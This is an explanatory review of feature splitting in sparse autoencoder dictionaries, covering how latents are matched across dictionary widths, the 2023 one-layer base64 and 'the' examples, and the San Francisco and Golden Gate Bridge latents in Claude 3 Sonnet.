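# Feature splitting and feature families in million-latent sparse autoencoder dictionaries

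## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries and how two of them are compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on one tiny language model. As the dictionaries grew, one broad direction tended to be replaced by several narrower ones, which the team called feature splitting. Dictionaries have since reached 34 million directions for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether splitting continues at that scale bears on whether a model has a definite number of features at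 all. To find out, researchers need to tell which directions in a large dictionary correspond to a given direction in a small one. They have several methods for doing this, and the methods can contradict each other.

### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, and later layers compute only from these vectors. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, each vector has 768 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

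These numbers mostly can't be interpreted one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) describe a single neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They looked for directions instead. On this view, a feature is a property that the model itself represents, each feature has its own direction in the space, and the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. Its vector would contain some amount of the directions for tennis, Djokovic, an event in England and a decisive victory, while nearly every other direction would be absent.

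A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more properties than that are presumably useful for modelling human language. The proposed solution is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap a little, so a readout along one of them also picks up some of its neighbours. This interference, as Shi and colleagues call it, stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

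A toy case shows why rarity helps. Suppose one number represents two features that are never negative, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. If only one feature is present, the number's sign identifies it and its size gives the amount. A decoder that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU decoder) can therefore recover both features correctly except on inputs where both occur, and if each feature is rare, those inputs are much rarer still. According to Shi and colleagues, as the two features become sparser, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have more room than this, because they contain many more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

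Superposition is still a hypothesis about trained language models. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from a great many activation vectors (8 billion in the 2023 work). It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a non-negative number for each unit i:

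fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, cᵢ a learned offset, and fᵢ(x) the unit's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the unit's decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and b is a fixed offset. A latent is a unit together with its activation and decoder direction. Anthropic's papers call this a "feature", but it is useful to distinguish the two terms because a latent is a product of training and may not capture a property that the model represents.

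For the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average over tokens of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is an L1 penalty on the total amount of activation, scaled by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose (5 in these runs). The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. TopK autoencoders omit the penalty and instead keep the k largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

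Both recipes train for accurate reconstruction from little activation. Latents that a person can interpret are a by-product that training does not always produce, because neither recipe includes any measure of meaning.

A latent's encoder vector determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, he found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder vector and its decoder direction. So two latents could have very similar decoder directions and still fire on different inputs.

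A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, and its L0 is the average number active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, all with an L0 below 300. In the widest dictionary, fewer than one latent in 100,000 is active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

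Many of those latents do nothing. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, and as a matter of arithmetic this changes the picture of scale quite a bit:

| Width | Dead | Alive latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the narrowest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents. The test for whether a latent is alive is a little imprecise for rare features, because a latent for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually look dead.

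Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrow dictionary. For example, three latents replace a single latent for base64-encoded text.

### Matching a latent to its counterpart

Each dictionary starts training from random weights, so a wider dictionary contains no record of how its latents relate to those in a narrower one. The terms "parent" and "child" are therefore figurative, and links between latents have to be inferred from some measure of similarity.

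The cheapest measure compares decoder directions. For latent j in one dictionary and latent k in another, both trained at the same place in the same model, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(dⱼ, dₖ) = dⱼ · dₖ / (‖dⱼ‖ ‖dₖ‖)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. For each latent in the wider dictionary, Leask and colleagues find the closest decoder direction in the narrower one and accept a correspondence if the cosine clears a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for dictionaries on GPT-2 small and at 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They chose these values through exploratory tests of the cosine above which a latent copied from the wider dictionary into the narrower one starts to harm the reconstruction, a sign that the narrower dictionary already had its content. The thresholds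 correspond to angles of about 46 and 66 degrees respectively, so they differ widely in how similar two directions must be, and neither is guaranteed to suit a dictionary of 34 million latents on a different model.

Some latents would also fail to match between two dictionaries of the same width. When Leask and colleagues compared same-size GPT-2 dictionaries, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, so this baseline mismatch was low. I would not expect it to be as low in other settings.

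*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that for Pythia-160M, a small open model, the average cosine similarity between dictionaries trained from different random seeds falls as the number of latents rises.

Paulo and Belrose also paired latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall assignment in which every latent has exactly one partner. For two dictionaries of equal width, this gave nearly the same averages as taking each latent's nearest neighbour. The method is unsuitable for studying splitting because it allows a parent only one partner. If eleven latents have replaced the parent, ten of them go unmatched or are paired with unrelated latents.

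A different approach ignores directions and looks at firing. Run both dictionaries over the same text, write down each latent's activation at every token, and compare the two long lists:

ρ(j, k) = E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

E stands for the average over tokens. The value is 1 if the latents always fire together in fixed proportion and 0 if they never fire on the same token. Bricken and colleagues used the ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first and makes little difference for latents that rarely fire. The big advantage of activation similarity is that it works between different models, whose decoder directions are in unrelated spaces. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds and found that the median latent in one dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. However, activation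 similarity takes more compute and depends on the choice of text. Leask and colleagues preferred decoder cosine because it takes less compute and reflects what a latent does to the reconstruction.

Both measures treat the two latents as equals, which suits splitting poorly because one latent is broad and the other narrow. A latent for mathematical prose and a latent for the word "the" in topology may match perfectly on topology and still have a low activation similarity, because the broad one also fires on many other tokens. The masked cosine of Bricken and colleagues addresses this by computing the cosine of the activations twice, each time using only the tokens on which one of the two latents fires, and keeping the larger value. They drew a link between latents when the result exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing some of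 the richness of the splitting.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) made the measure directed. They computed the cosine over only the tokens on which the candidate child fires, then multiplied it by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's. They hoped this would weaken links to latents that barely activate. A link required a score of at least 0.6.

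A latent's energy is its average squared activation. If two latents fire in fixed proportion wherever they overlap, their cosine over the child's tokens is the square root of the share of the child's energy that falls on tokens where the parent also fires. A cosine threshold of 0.4 then requires that share to be at least 16%, and a threshold of 0.6 requires 36%. Both are far below the 100% that would mean the child fires only where the parent does.

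### When directions and firing patterns disagree

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use two short constructions to prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can diverge as far as possible.

Suppose the model's activation always lies along one direction g, with a strength z that varies from token to token. One latent has decoder direction g and fires only when z is at most 2. Another has the same decoder direction and fires only when z is above 2. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same token.

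For the opposite case, let the activation vector be z times the sum of two perpendicular directions, and give each direction its own latent with activation z. The reconstruction is again exact. The two latents always have equal activations, so their activation similarity is 1, while their decoder cosine is 0.

The two measures can disagree, but these constructions don't establish how often they do in trained dictionaries. Leask and colleagues have some evidence that disagreement is uncommon among close matches. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, the measures agreed well wherever decoder cosine exceeded 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. But those dictionaries are tiny and differ in width only by a factor of two. The constructions also differ in how plausible they are under an L1 penalty. The pair firing in unison could be replaced by a single latent pointing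 between the two directions, which would reconstruct the same thing with about 30% less penalty. The pair sharing one direction incurs no more penalty than a single latent would, and it matches what happens in a split, where two latents with the same direction divide up the occasions on which a broader one would fire. Disagreement is therefore most likely in the cases that matter for counting splits.

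Suvorikova and colleagues respond by dropping the search for a single best match and borrowing from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one heap of earth into the shape of another with the least work. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total energy. Each unit of weight moved from latent j to latent k adds 2 − 2ρ(j, k) to a running total. This amount is 0 for identical firing patterns and 2 for latents that never fire together. The transport plan moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other while minimizing the total plus a small extra term, which spreads the weight out and makes the solution unique. The total measures how different the dictionaries are, and the plan records what fraction of each latent's weight went to each latent in the other dictionary.

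Those fractions can differ widely for the same pair of latents, which a single similarity score would hide. In two dictionaries of 64 latents trained on TinyStories-1M, a toy language model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the weight the second received.

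This framework's evidence on splitting is so far theoretical. The experiments compare dictionaries of equal width trained from different seeds. The result on splits concerns an idealised parent and its children in isolation, whereas in a full dictionary every latent competes for the same weight. Suvorikova and colleagues also caution that the fractions depend on the text and on the size of the spreading term, and do not establish that two latents mean the same thing. Their measurements of weak latents are relevant to wide dictionaries, because splitting divides a parent's energy among its children and so tends to produce weak latents. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, the weakest latents, holding about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between dictionaries.

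### One latent split into eleven

In an idealized split, a parent latent fires with strength z and has energy m. A wider dictionary replaces it with n children that share its decoder direction. Each child fires with the parent's strength on an equal share of the parent's tokens and has an equal share of its energy, and no two children fire on the same token.

The activation similarity between the parent and one child follows in a line. The average product of their activations is m/n, because the child equals the parent where it fires and is zero elsewhere. The parent's energy is m and the child's is m/n. So

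ρ = (m/n) / √(m · m/n) = 1/√n

For eleven children, the similarity is 0.30. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that a child with a share s of the parent's energy has a similarity of √s to the parent. The masked cosine is 1 for any number of children n, because the parent's and child's activations are identical on the child's tokens.

Alive latents grew about 11-fold between the narrowest and widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. If splitting accounted for all of that growth, which is not necessarily the case, the average parent would have about eleven children.

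The table includes two more measures. The first is the F1 score, which Peng and colleagues use as part of their definition of recovering a feature. It combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's cases in which the latent fires. Here the parent is used in place of the feature. The second, in the last row, is the share of the parent's weight that the transport plan assigns to each child.

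| Parent compared with one child | 2 children | 6 children | 11 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation similarity | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Masked cosine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Transported share | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.4 on activation similarity, an even split into six children yields six links, but an even split into seven yields none, even though the relationship is the same. Uneven splits are also limited. If the children never fire together, the squares of their similarities to the parent sum to at most 1, so at most six children can reach 0.4 and at most two can reach 0.7, however many there are. Transport avoids the threshold, but splitting still makes the parent and children look dissimilar. The plan correctly sends all of the parent's weight to its eleven children, yet the resulting distance is 1.40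 out of a possible 2.

Decoder cosine looks perfect in the table only because the example gives every child the parent's exact direction. Real children presumably add another component. If that component is at right angles to the parent and as long as the part they share, the cosine is 0.71, just over the threshold that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. With a slightly longer component, the child would count as unrelated under that threshold. Under their Gemma Scope threshold, it would still count as related until the component was more than twice as long as the shared part.

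The masked cosine can instead overstate similarity. If one latent fires at a steady level on every token and another fires at a steady level on only a few, their masked cosine is 1 even if they represent unrelated things. The number of splits found between two dictionaries therefore depends on the measure and the threshold as well as on the dictionaries. This dependence gets worse as splits get finer, because plain activation similarity misses the children of a latent that has split many ways, while the masked cosine can assign unrelated children to a broad latent.

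## Splitting in the one-layer dictionaries of 2023

Bricken and colleagues found splitting mostly by examining what individual latents fire on, so their best-known examples depend little on a similarity threshold. They studied a very small transformer with one attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one MLP block, a layer of 512 neurons that processes each token separately. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained dictionaries on the neurons' activations.

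Latents are unusually easy to check in a one-layer model because, after the MLP block, the model only converts the block's output into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A latent's decoder direction therefore shows almost directly which tokens the latent makes more or less likely. Bricken and colleagues call these effects the latent's logit weights. Dictionary training doesn't use them, so if a latent fires on Arabic script and also raises the scores of Arabic characters, the higher scores are independent evidence that the latent represents Arabic script.

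The main series has six dictionaries, from 512 latents to 131,072, all with the same penalty coefficient. Most of the worked examples come from the narrowest three, which have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, 168 latents never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and latents that rare were almost never interpretable. The other 3,636 fired more often. When the researchers replaced the neuron values with this dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. With the widest dictionary it kept 94.5%, so the additional latents capture something the model uses.

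### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as text, using the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for it, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens. The 16,384-latent dictionary has "many more", which Bricken and colleagues don't count.

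Two of the three were fairly easy to interpret. One fires mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. They raise the scores of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits. Because "89" becomes one token, a lone "8" never comes directly before a lone "9". A single-digit token therefore carries some information about what comes next, even in a random string.

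The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Computers store a space as the eight bits 00100000. Base64 splits the 24 bits of three spaces into four groups of six, 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g, so six spaces become "ICAgICAg". This suggested that the latent might respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings on which this latent and the letter and digit latents fired most strongly. Only this latent's strings contained stretches of ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters.

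Base64 decodes only in groups of four characters, so the researchers had to choose where to start decoding. They chose the substring that gave the most printable characters, which biases the test towards finding text, but this bias does not easily explain the contrast with the other two latents. A more serious limit is that the test covers only the strongest activations, and Bricken and colleagues found elsewhere that weak activations fit their interpretations less well.

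The three latents divide base64 by two criteria, whether a token is a letter or a digit and whether the whole string encodes English. These criteria overlap because strings that encode English contain both letters and digits. All three latents have similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors differ more, which helps keep each one from firing on the others' tokens.

Splitting was also uneven. The number of usable latents grew about sevenfold between these two dictionaries, but the number of base64 latents only tripled. The paper does not report how many of the 512 latents split, or into how many parts.

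Arabic script, like base64, had several latents. In a random sample of text, the main Arabic-script latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues report that rare gaps like this in a main latent's coverage often occur where another latent for the same context fires.

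### The letter P and the word "the"

Narrow dictionaries contain many latents that fire on only one token, and seemingly on every instance of it. One fires on " P" where it begins a word, as in "Pattern", which the tokenizer splits into " P" and "attern". These latents looked like a bug at first, because a transformer can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without its MLP block and would gain little from using neurons for that.

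In wider dictionaries, the P latent split into a collection of latents, each firing on " P" in a different context and raising the scores of different continuations. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model had many P features, which a narrow dictionary merged because it had too few latents to separate them. They found the finer P latents by manual inspection, not with a similarity measure, so the example shows that such splits exist but not how common they are.

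*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the same latents as an example of undesirable splitting, in which a dictionary uses dozens of latents for one letter because this keeps fewer latents active at a time. On this reading, the finer latents result from the training method, and the model need not contain a separate feature for each.

The same dispute arises over "the". In the second-widest dictionary of the series, more than a hundred latents respond primarily to that word, each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which reprints the study, sets out two hypotheses. The model may use a compositional code, with one feature for "the" and another for physics, and the dictionary fuses the two into a single latent.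 Or it may use a local code, at least in part, with a separate feature for "the" in physics.

Bricken and colleagues granted that their L1 penalty might favour fusing features, since one active latent is sparser than two. They still believed that the local code was partly real, because of how logits combine. Separate features for "the" and physics would each add to a token's logit, and adding logits multiplies odds. Suppose a preceding "the" multiplies the odds of "Lagrangian" by 5 and a physics context multiplies them by 100, for a combined factor of 500. If the correct factor for "the" in a physics text is 2,000, a dedicated feature can supply it, but the two separate features can't do so without making "Lagrangian" too likely after "the" in a cookery book or after other words in a physics paper.

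This is a good reason for a one-layer model to use a local code, but it doesn't show that the model does. The argument also depends on the model having no later layers. In a deeper model, later layers could combine separate features for "the" and physics before making the prediction, so the argument is much weaker for a dictionary trained on activations from the middle of a large model.

### Mathematics, physics and latents with two parents

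Bricken and colleagues traced how latents for technical writing split across several dictionary widths. The 512-latent dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical settings. The researchers used the masked cosine to link these to latents in wider dictionaries. The wider dictionaries separate different subjects, and also separate "the" from "a" because slightly different noun phrases follow the two articles.

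The finer latents also raise the scores of more specific words:

| Latent | Dictionary width | Next tokens it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "the" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

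The wider dictionary's latents therefore differ in their effect on the model's predictions, as well as in which tokens activate them. However, this evidence doesn't settle the dispute over local and compositional codes. If a latent fused a "the" feature with a topology feature, its decoder direction would be roughly the sum of theirs, so it would also raise the score of "quotient".

Bricken and colleagues found that latents could both split and merge from one dictionary width to the next, and described the structure as "more complex than a tree". In a tree, every finer latent would descend from exactly one broader latent. The paper also reports that narrow dictionaries often have latents for a given token in any context, or for any token in a given context, and that in wider dictionaries these split into latents for a particular token in a particular context. This is one source of merging,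 since a latent for "the" in physics has two natural parents, one for "the" and one for physics. Some of the merging could also come from the masked cosine, which can overstate similarity. The paper gives no count of merges, so it's hard to say how far the overall pattern departs from a tree.

To test whether the finer latents merely describe the training text and have little to do with the model, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what it has learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the latents fired on a single token. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

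In an automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one, because single-token latents are easy to predict. Claude also tried to pick out the next tokens that each latent promotes from a list that included random tokens. The shuffled model's latents scored about 50%, which is chance, while the real model's averaged 74%.

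Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found the same problem in deeper models. In many settings, across a wide range of Pythia sizes, dictionaries trained on randomly initialised models had explanation scores and reconstruction quality similar to those trained on the real models. A clear description of what a finer latent fires on is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the distinction, especially for single-token latents such as those for P. The latent's effects on next-token predictions are better evidence.

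### The conjecture of an idealised set

To explain all of these cases, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return with an unlimited dictionary size. These "true features" often come in clusters of similar features, which the model packs very tightly in superposition. A dictionary of limited size can't give each feature its own latent, so it returns somewhat less specific latents that cover approximately the same territory.

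In the researchers' earlier picture of superposition, features repelled one another and spread out roughly evenly, which limited interference. "Towards Monosemanticity" offered two explanations for why related features cluster instead. Related features may tend to fire together, but the researchers suspected that their similar effects on the output were more central. Features for full stops in different contexts, for instance, should all make the model expect a space and a capital letter, so they call for similar neuron activity and end up with similar directions. The letter and digit latents for base64 fit this account, since they promote nearly the same tokens. When the researchers plotted the decoder directions of the three narrowest dictionaries together on a plane, latents for base64 and for Arabic script from all three formed tight clusters.

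They inferred that, if the conjecture holds, finding the correct number of latents matters less than it might seem, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable, coarser view. They also inferred that a small dictionary can summarize the model's features, which would be valuable for large models with far too many to read. In a shorter account of the work, Bricken and colleagues call the number of latents a "knob" that varies the resolution at which researchers see the model. Their base64 investigation had worked this way, starting with one broad latent and then examining the finer ones that replaced it.

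The conjecture would also explain the two apparent bugs. A latent for every " P" would be several true features collapsed into one, and three latents for base64 would be finer features that make sense on close inspection.

If merging is common, the inference about summaries is weaker. The latent for "the" in physics appears among the replacements for both the broad physics latent and the broad latent for "the", so the broad latents summarize overlapping sets of narrower latents.

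Bricken and colleagues kept finding more latents, and rarer ones, as they widened the dictionaries, which suggested to them that even 131,072 latents had not captured all the features of a model with 512 neurons. Some latents in the wide dictionaries were extremely narrow. One sequence of them seemed to reproduce part of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" from software licences, which the model had presumably memorised.

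The researchers themselves offered a rival explanation for this. Some features might be continuous families, like the points on a curve, rather than single directions. A dictionary could cover such a family with ever more closely spaced latents without reaching a natural stopping point. They acknowledged that, in some versions of this theory, the correct number of features may not be well defined.

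### What a larger model could confirm or overturn

In 2023 it was uncertain whether anyone could afford to find out. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 latents for each neuron, trained on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Rare features might also require training it on much of the large model's own training text. Templeton and colleagues recalled the following year that scaling had been a major concern. Several of the 2023 claims depended on it:

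- Broad latents give way to several narrower ones as a dictionary grows. If this came from the small size of the model or from its single layer, it should become rare or disappear in a large one.
- Much of the splitting produces latents for a token in a context. A one-layer model has little opportunity to represent anything more abstract, so a larger model might have splits between ideas instead of between uses of "the".
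- Finer latents have different effects on the model's output. In a deep model researchers can't read those effects straight from the decoder direction, because many layers still follow, and would have to intervene on latents and observe the result.
- Related latents have similar directions because they promote similar next tokens. In the middle of a large model, where a latent's effect on the next token is much less direct, clusters might be weaker or have another cause.
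- Latents merge as well as split between widths. A larger model could show whether this is an occasional complication or common enough to make small dictionaries poor summaries.
- An unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. If splitting stopped while a dictionary still had latents to spare, that would count in favour of the conjecture. Continued splitting could not refute it, since every real dictionary is finite, but it would make the idealised set less useful as a guide to what any dictionary contains.

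## What split in the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary for GPT-4. Both teams mainly wanted to test whether the method works on a large model. The Sonnet paper discusses splitting in a short passage and the GPT-4 paper mentions it only in passing, so there is much less evidence on it than the size of the dictionaries suggests.

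### Training on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2023 dictionaries decomposed the neurons of an MLP block, while the Sonnet dictionaries decompose the residual stream, the running vector that every attention and MLP block reads from and adds its output to. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the output of all earlier layers, which they hoped would reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers.

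The 2023 and 2024 studies differ in model size, model depth and where in the model the dictionary's input activations come from. If splitting looks different in the two studies, any of these differences could be the reason.

The three Sonnet dictionaries are better matched with one another, since they share a layer and a penalty coefficient, but they differ in more than width. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the widest dictionary to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget, and they tuned the learning rates. The dictionaries could also still differ meaningfully in sparsity under their shared ceiling of 300 active latents per token. Sparsity affects splitting too. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studies Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, reports more frequent splitting in sparser dictionaries. If the widest Sonnet dictionary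 is also the sparsest, some of its splits may come from sparsity.

Anthropic trained the Sonnet dictionaries on text resembling part of the model's pretraining data. Their training data included no images and none of the user-assistant conversations used to fine-tune Sonnet, so distinctions that Sonnet makes mainly in conversation were unlikely to get their own latents.

### One San Francisco latent becomes eleven

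Templeton and colleagues give one example of a split with counts at all three widths. The 1-million dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two in its place, and the 34-million has eleven. They found this example while exploring the latents closest by decoder cosine to one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

| | 1 million | 4 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco latents | 1 | 2 | 11 |
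| Alive latents, relative to the narrowest | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Width, relative to the narrowest | 1 | 4 | 32 |

The number of San Francisco latents grows far more slowly than the nominal width but roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents, which is the better measure of size here because a dead latent can't have replaced anything. This single case doesn't show that every latent splits in proportion to the number of alive latents. The base64 latents of 2023 don't fit the pattern, since they only tripled while the number of usable latents grew about sevenfold.

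The rule also can't hold on average if wider dictionaries have latents on new topics, and Templeton and colleagues report some, including a group about earthquakes. If a third of the alive latents in the widest dictionary were on new topics and each of the others had one parent, the average latent in the narrowest dictionary would have about 7.6 successors. San Francisco would have split more than average, which is plausible because the city is much discussed and researchers chose it to illustrate splitting.

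Templeton and colleagues give no similarity threshold with the example, so the number eleven depends on their judgement about which latents belong.

Their discussion of splitting also doesn't say how many latents in the narrowest dictionary split, or at what rate. Nor does it test whether the eleven latents cover the cases of the original. Such a test would run the two dictionaries on the same text and compute two shares:

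- **Coverage** is the share of the broad latent's energy (its squared activation) that falls on tokens where at least one of the eleven fires.
- **Containment** is the share of the eleven latents' combined energy that falls on tokens where the broad latent fires.

If both were near 100%, the finer latents would together fire on almost the same tokens as the broad one. High coverage with low containment would mean that they also fire on many tokens where the San Francisco latent did not. A latent for Alcatraz, for instance, might fire on a discussion of prison films that never mentions the city. Low coverage would mean that some uses of the broad latent were now represented by latents left out of the count, or were no longer represented in the wider dictionary.

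The published example also doesn't connect the eleven latents to the two in the middle dictionary, so it can't show whether the latents form a tree across the three widths.

### A bridge with three possible parents

Some latents that Templeton and colleagues describe for other purposes give reason to doubt that the structure is a tree. One latent in the 1-million dictionary fires on tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Another fires on transport infrastructure such as trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Holding the transport latent at five times its maximum activation made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

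Counting the San Francisco latent, a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge could plausibly activate three broad latents. In the 34-million dictionary, the bridge has its own latent. If this latent took over part of what each of the three represented, it has three parents, much as the one-layer model's latent for "the" in physics had two. Templeton and colleagues don't trace its parents, so this is a guess based on what the latents fire on.

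The bridge latent is better evidence on whether a large model's finer latents stand for ideas or only for a word in a context. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. A latent tied to one token could not respond this way to several languages or to pictures. But the 1-million dictionary also has latents for particular words, such as one for "alone" and another for "be" in phrases like "want to be".

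The bridge latent is also broader than its name. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (text that the description cleanly identifies). The strong activations all fitted the description well, but the weak ones included text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The latent therefore looks much broader if every activation is counted than if only the strong ones are. A coverage test based on energy would make it look narrower than a count of every activation does, because squaring gives strong activations more weight.

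When the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The same kind of intervention could test whether finer latents have different effects from the broad one they replace. That would require intervening on the San Francisco latent and each of its eleven successors, and the published example doesn't include this comparison.

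A latent for errors in code would make a good second case. It fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero, array overflows and other bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues describe this latent only in the 1-million dictionary, but they suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error. If they are right, wider dictionaries should have separate latents for some of these kinds, and a programmer could list likely ones in advance. Checking for them would be a stronger test than finding a split and then interpreting its parts.

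### Messy splitting

In discussing safety, Templeton and colleagues warn that "messy feature splitting" could create illusions. A dictionary might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty in one of several possible ways, and some of the paper's results might depend on the grouping. They had seen no evidence of this.

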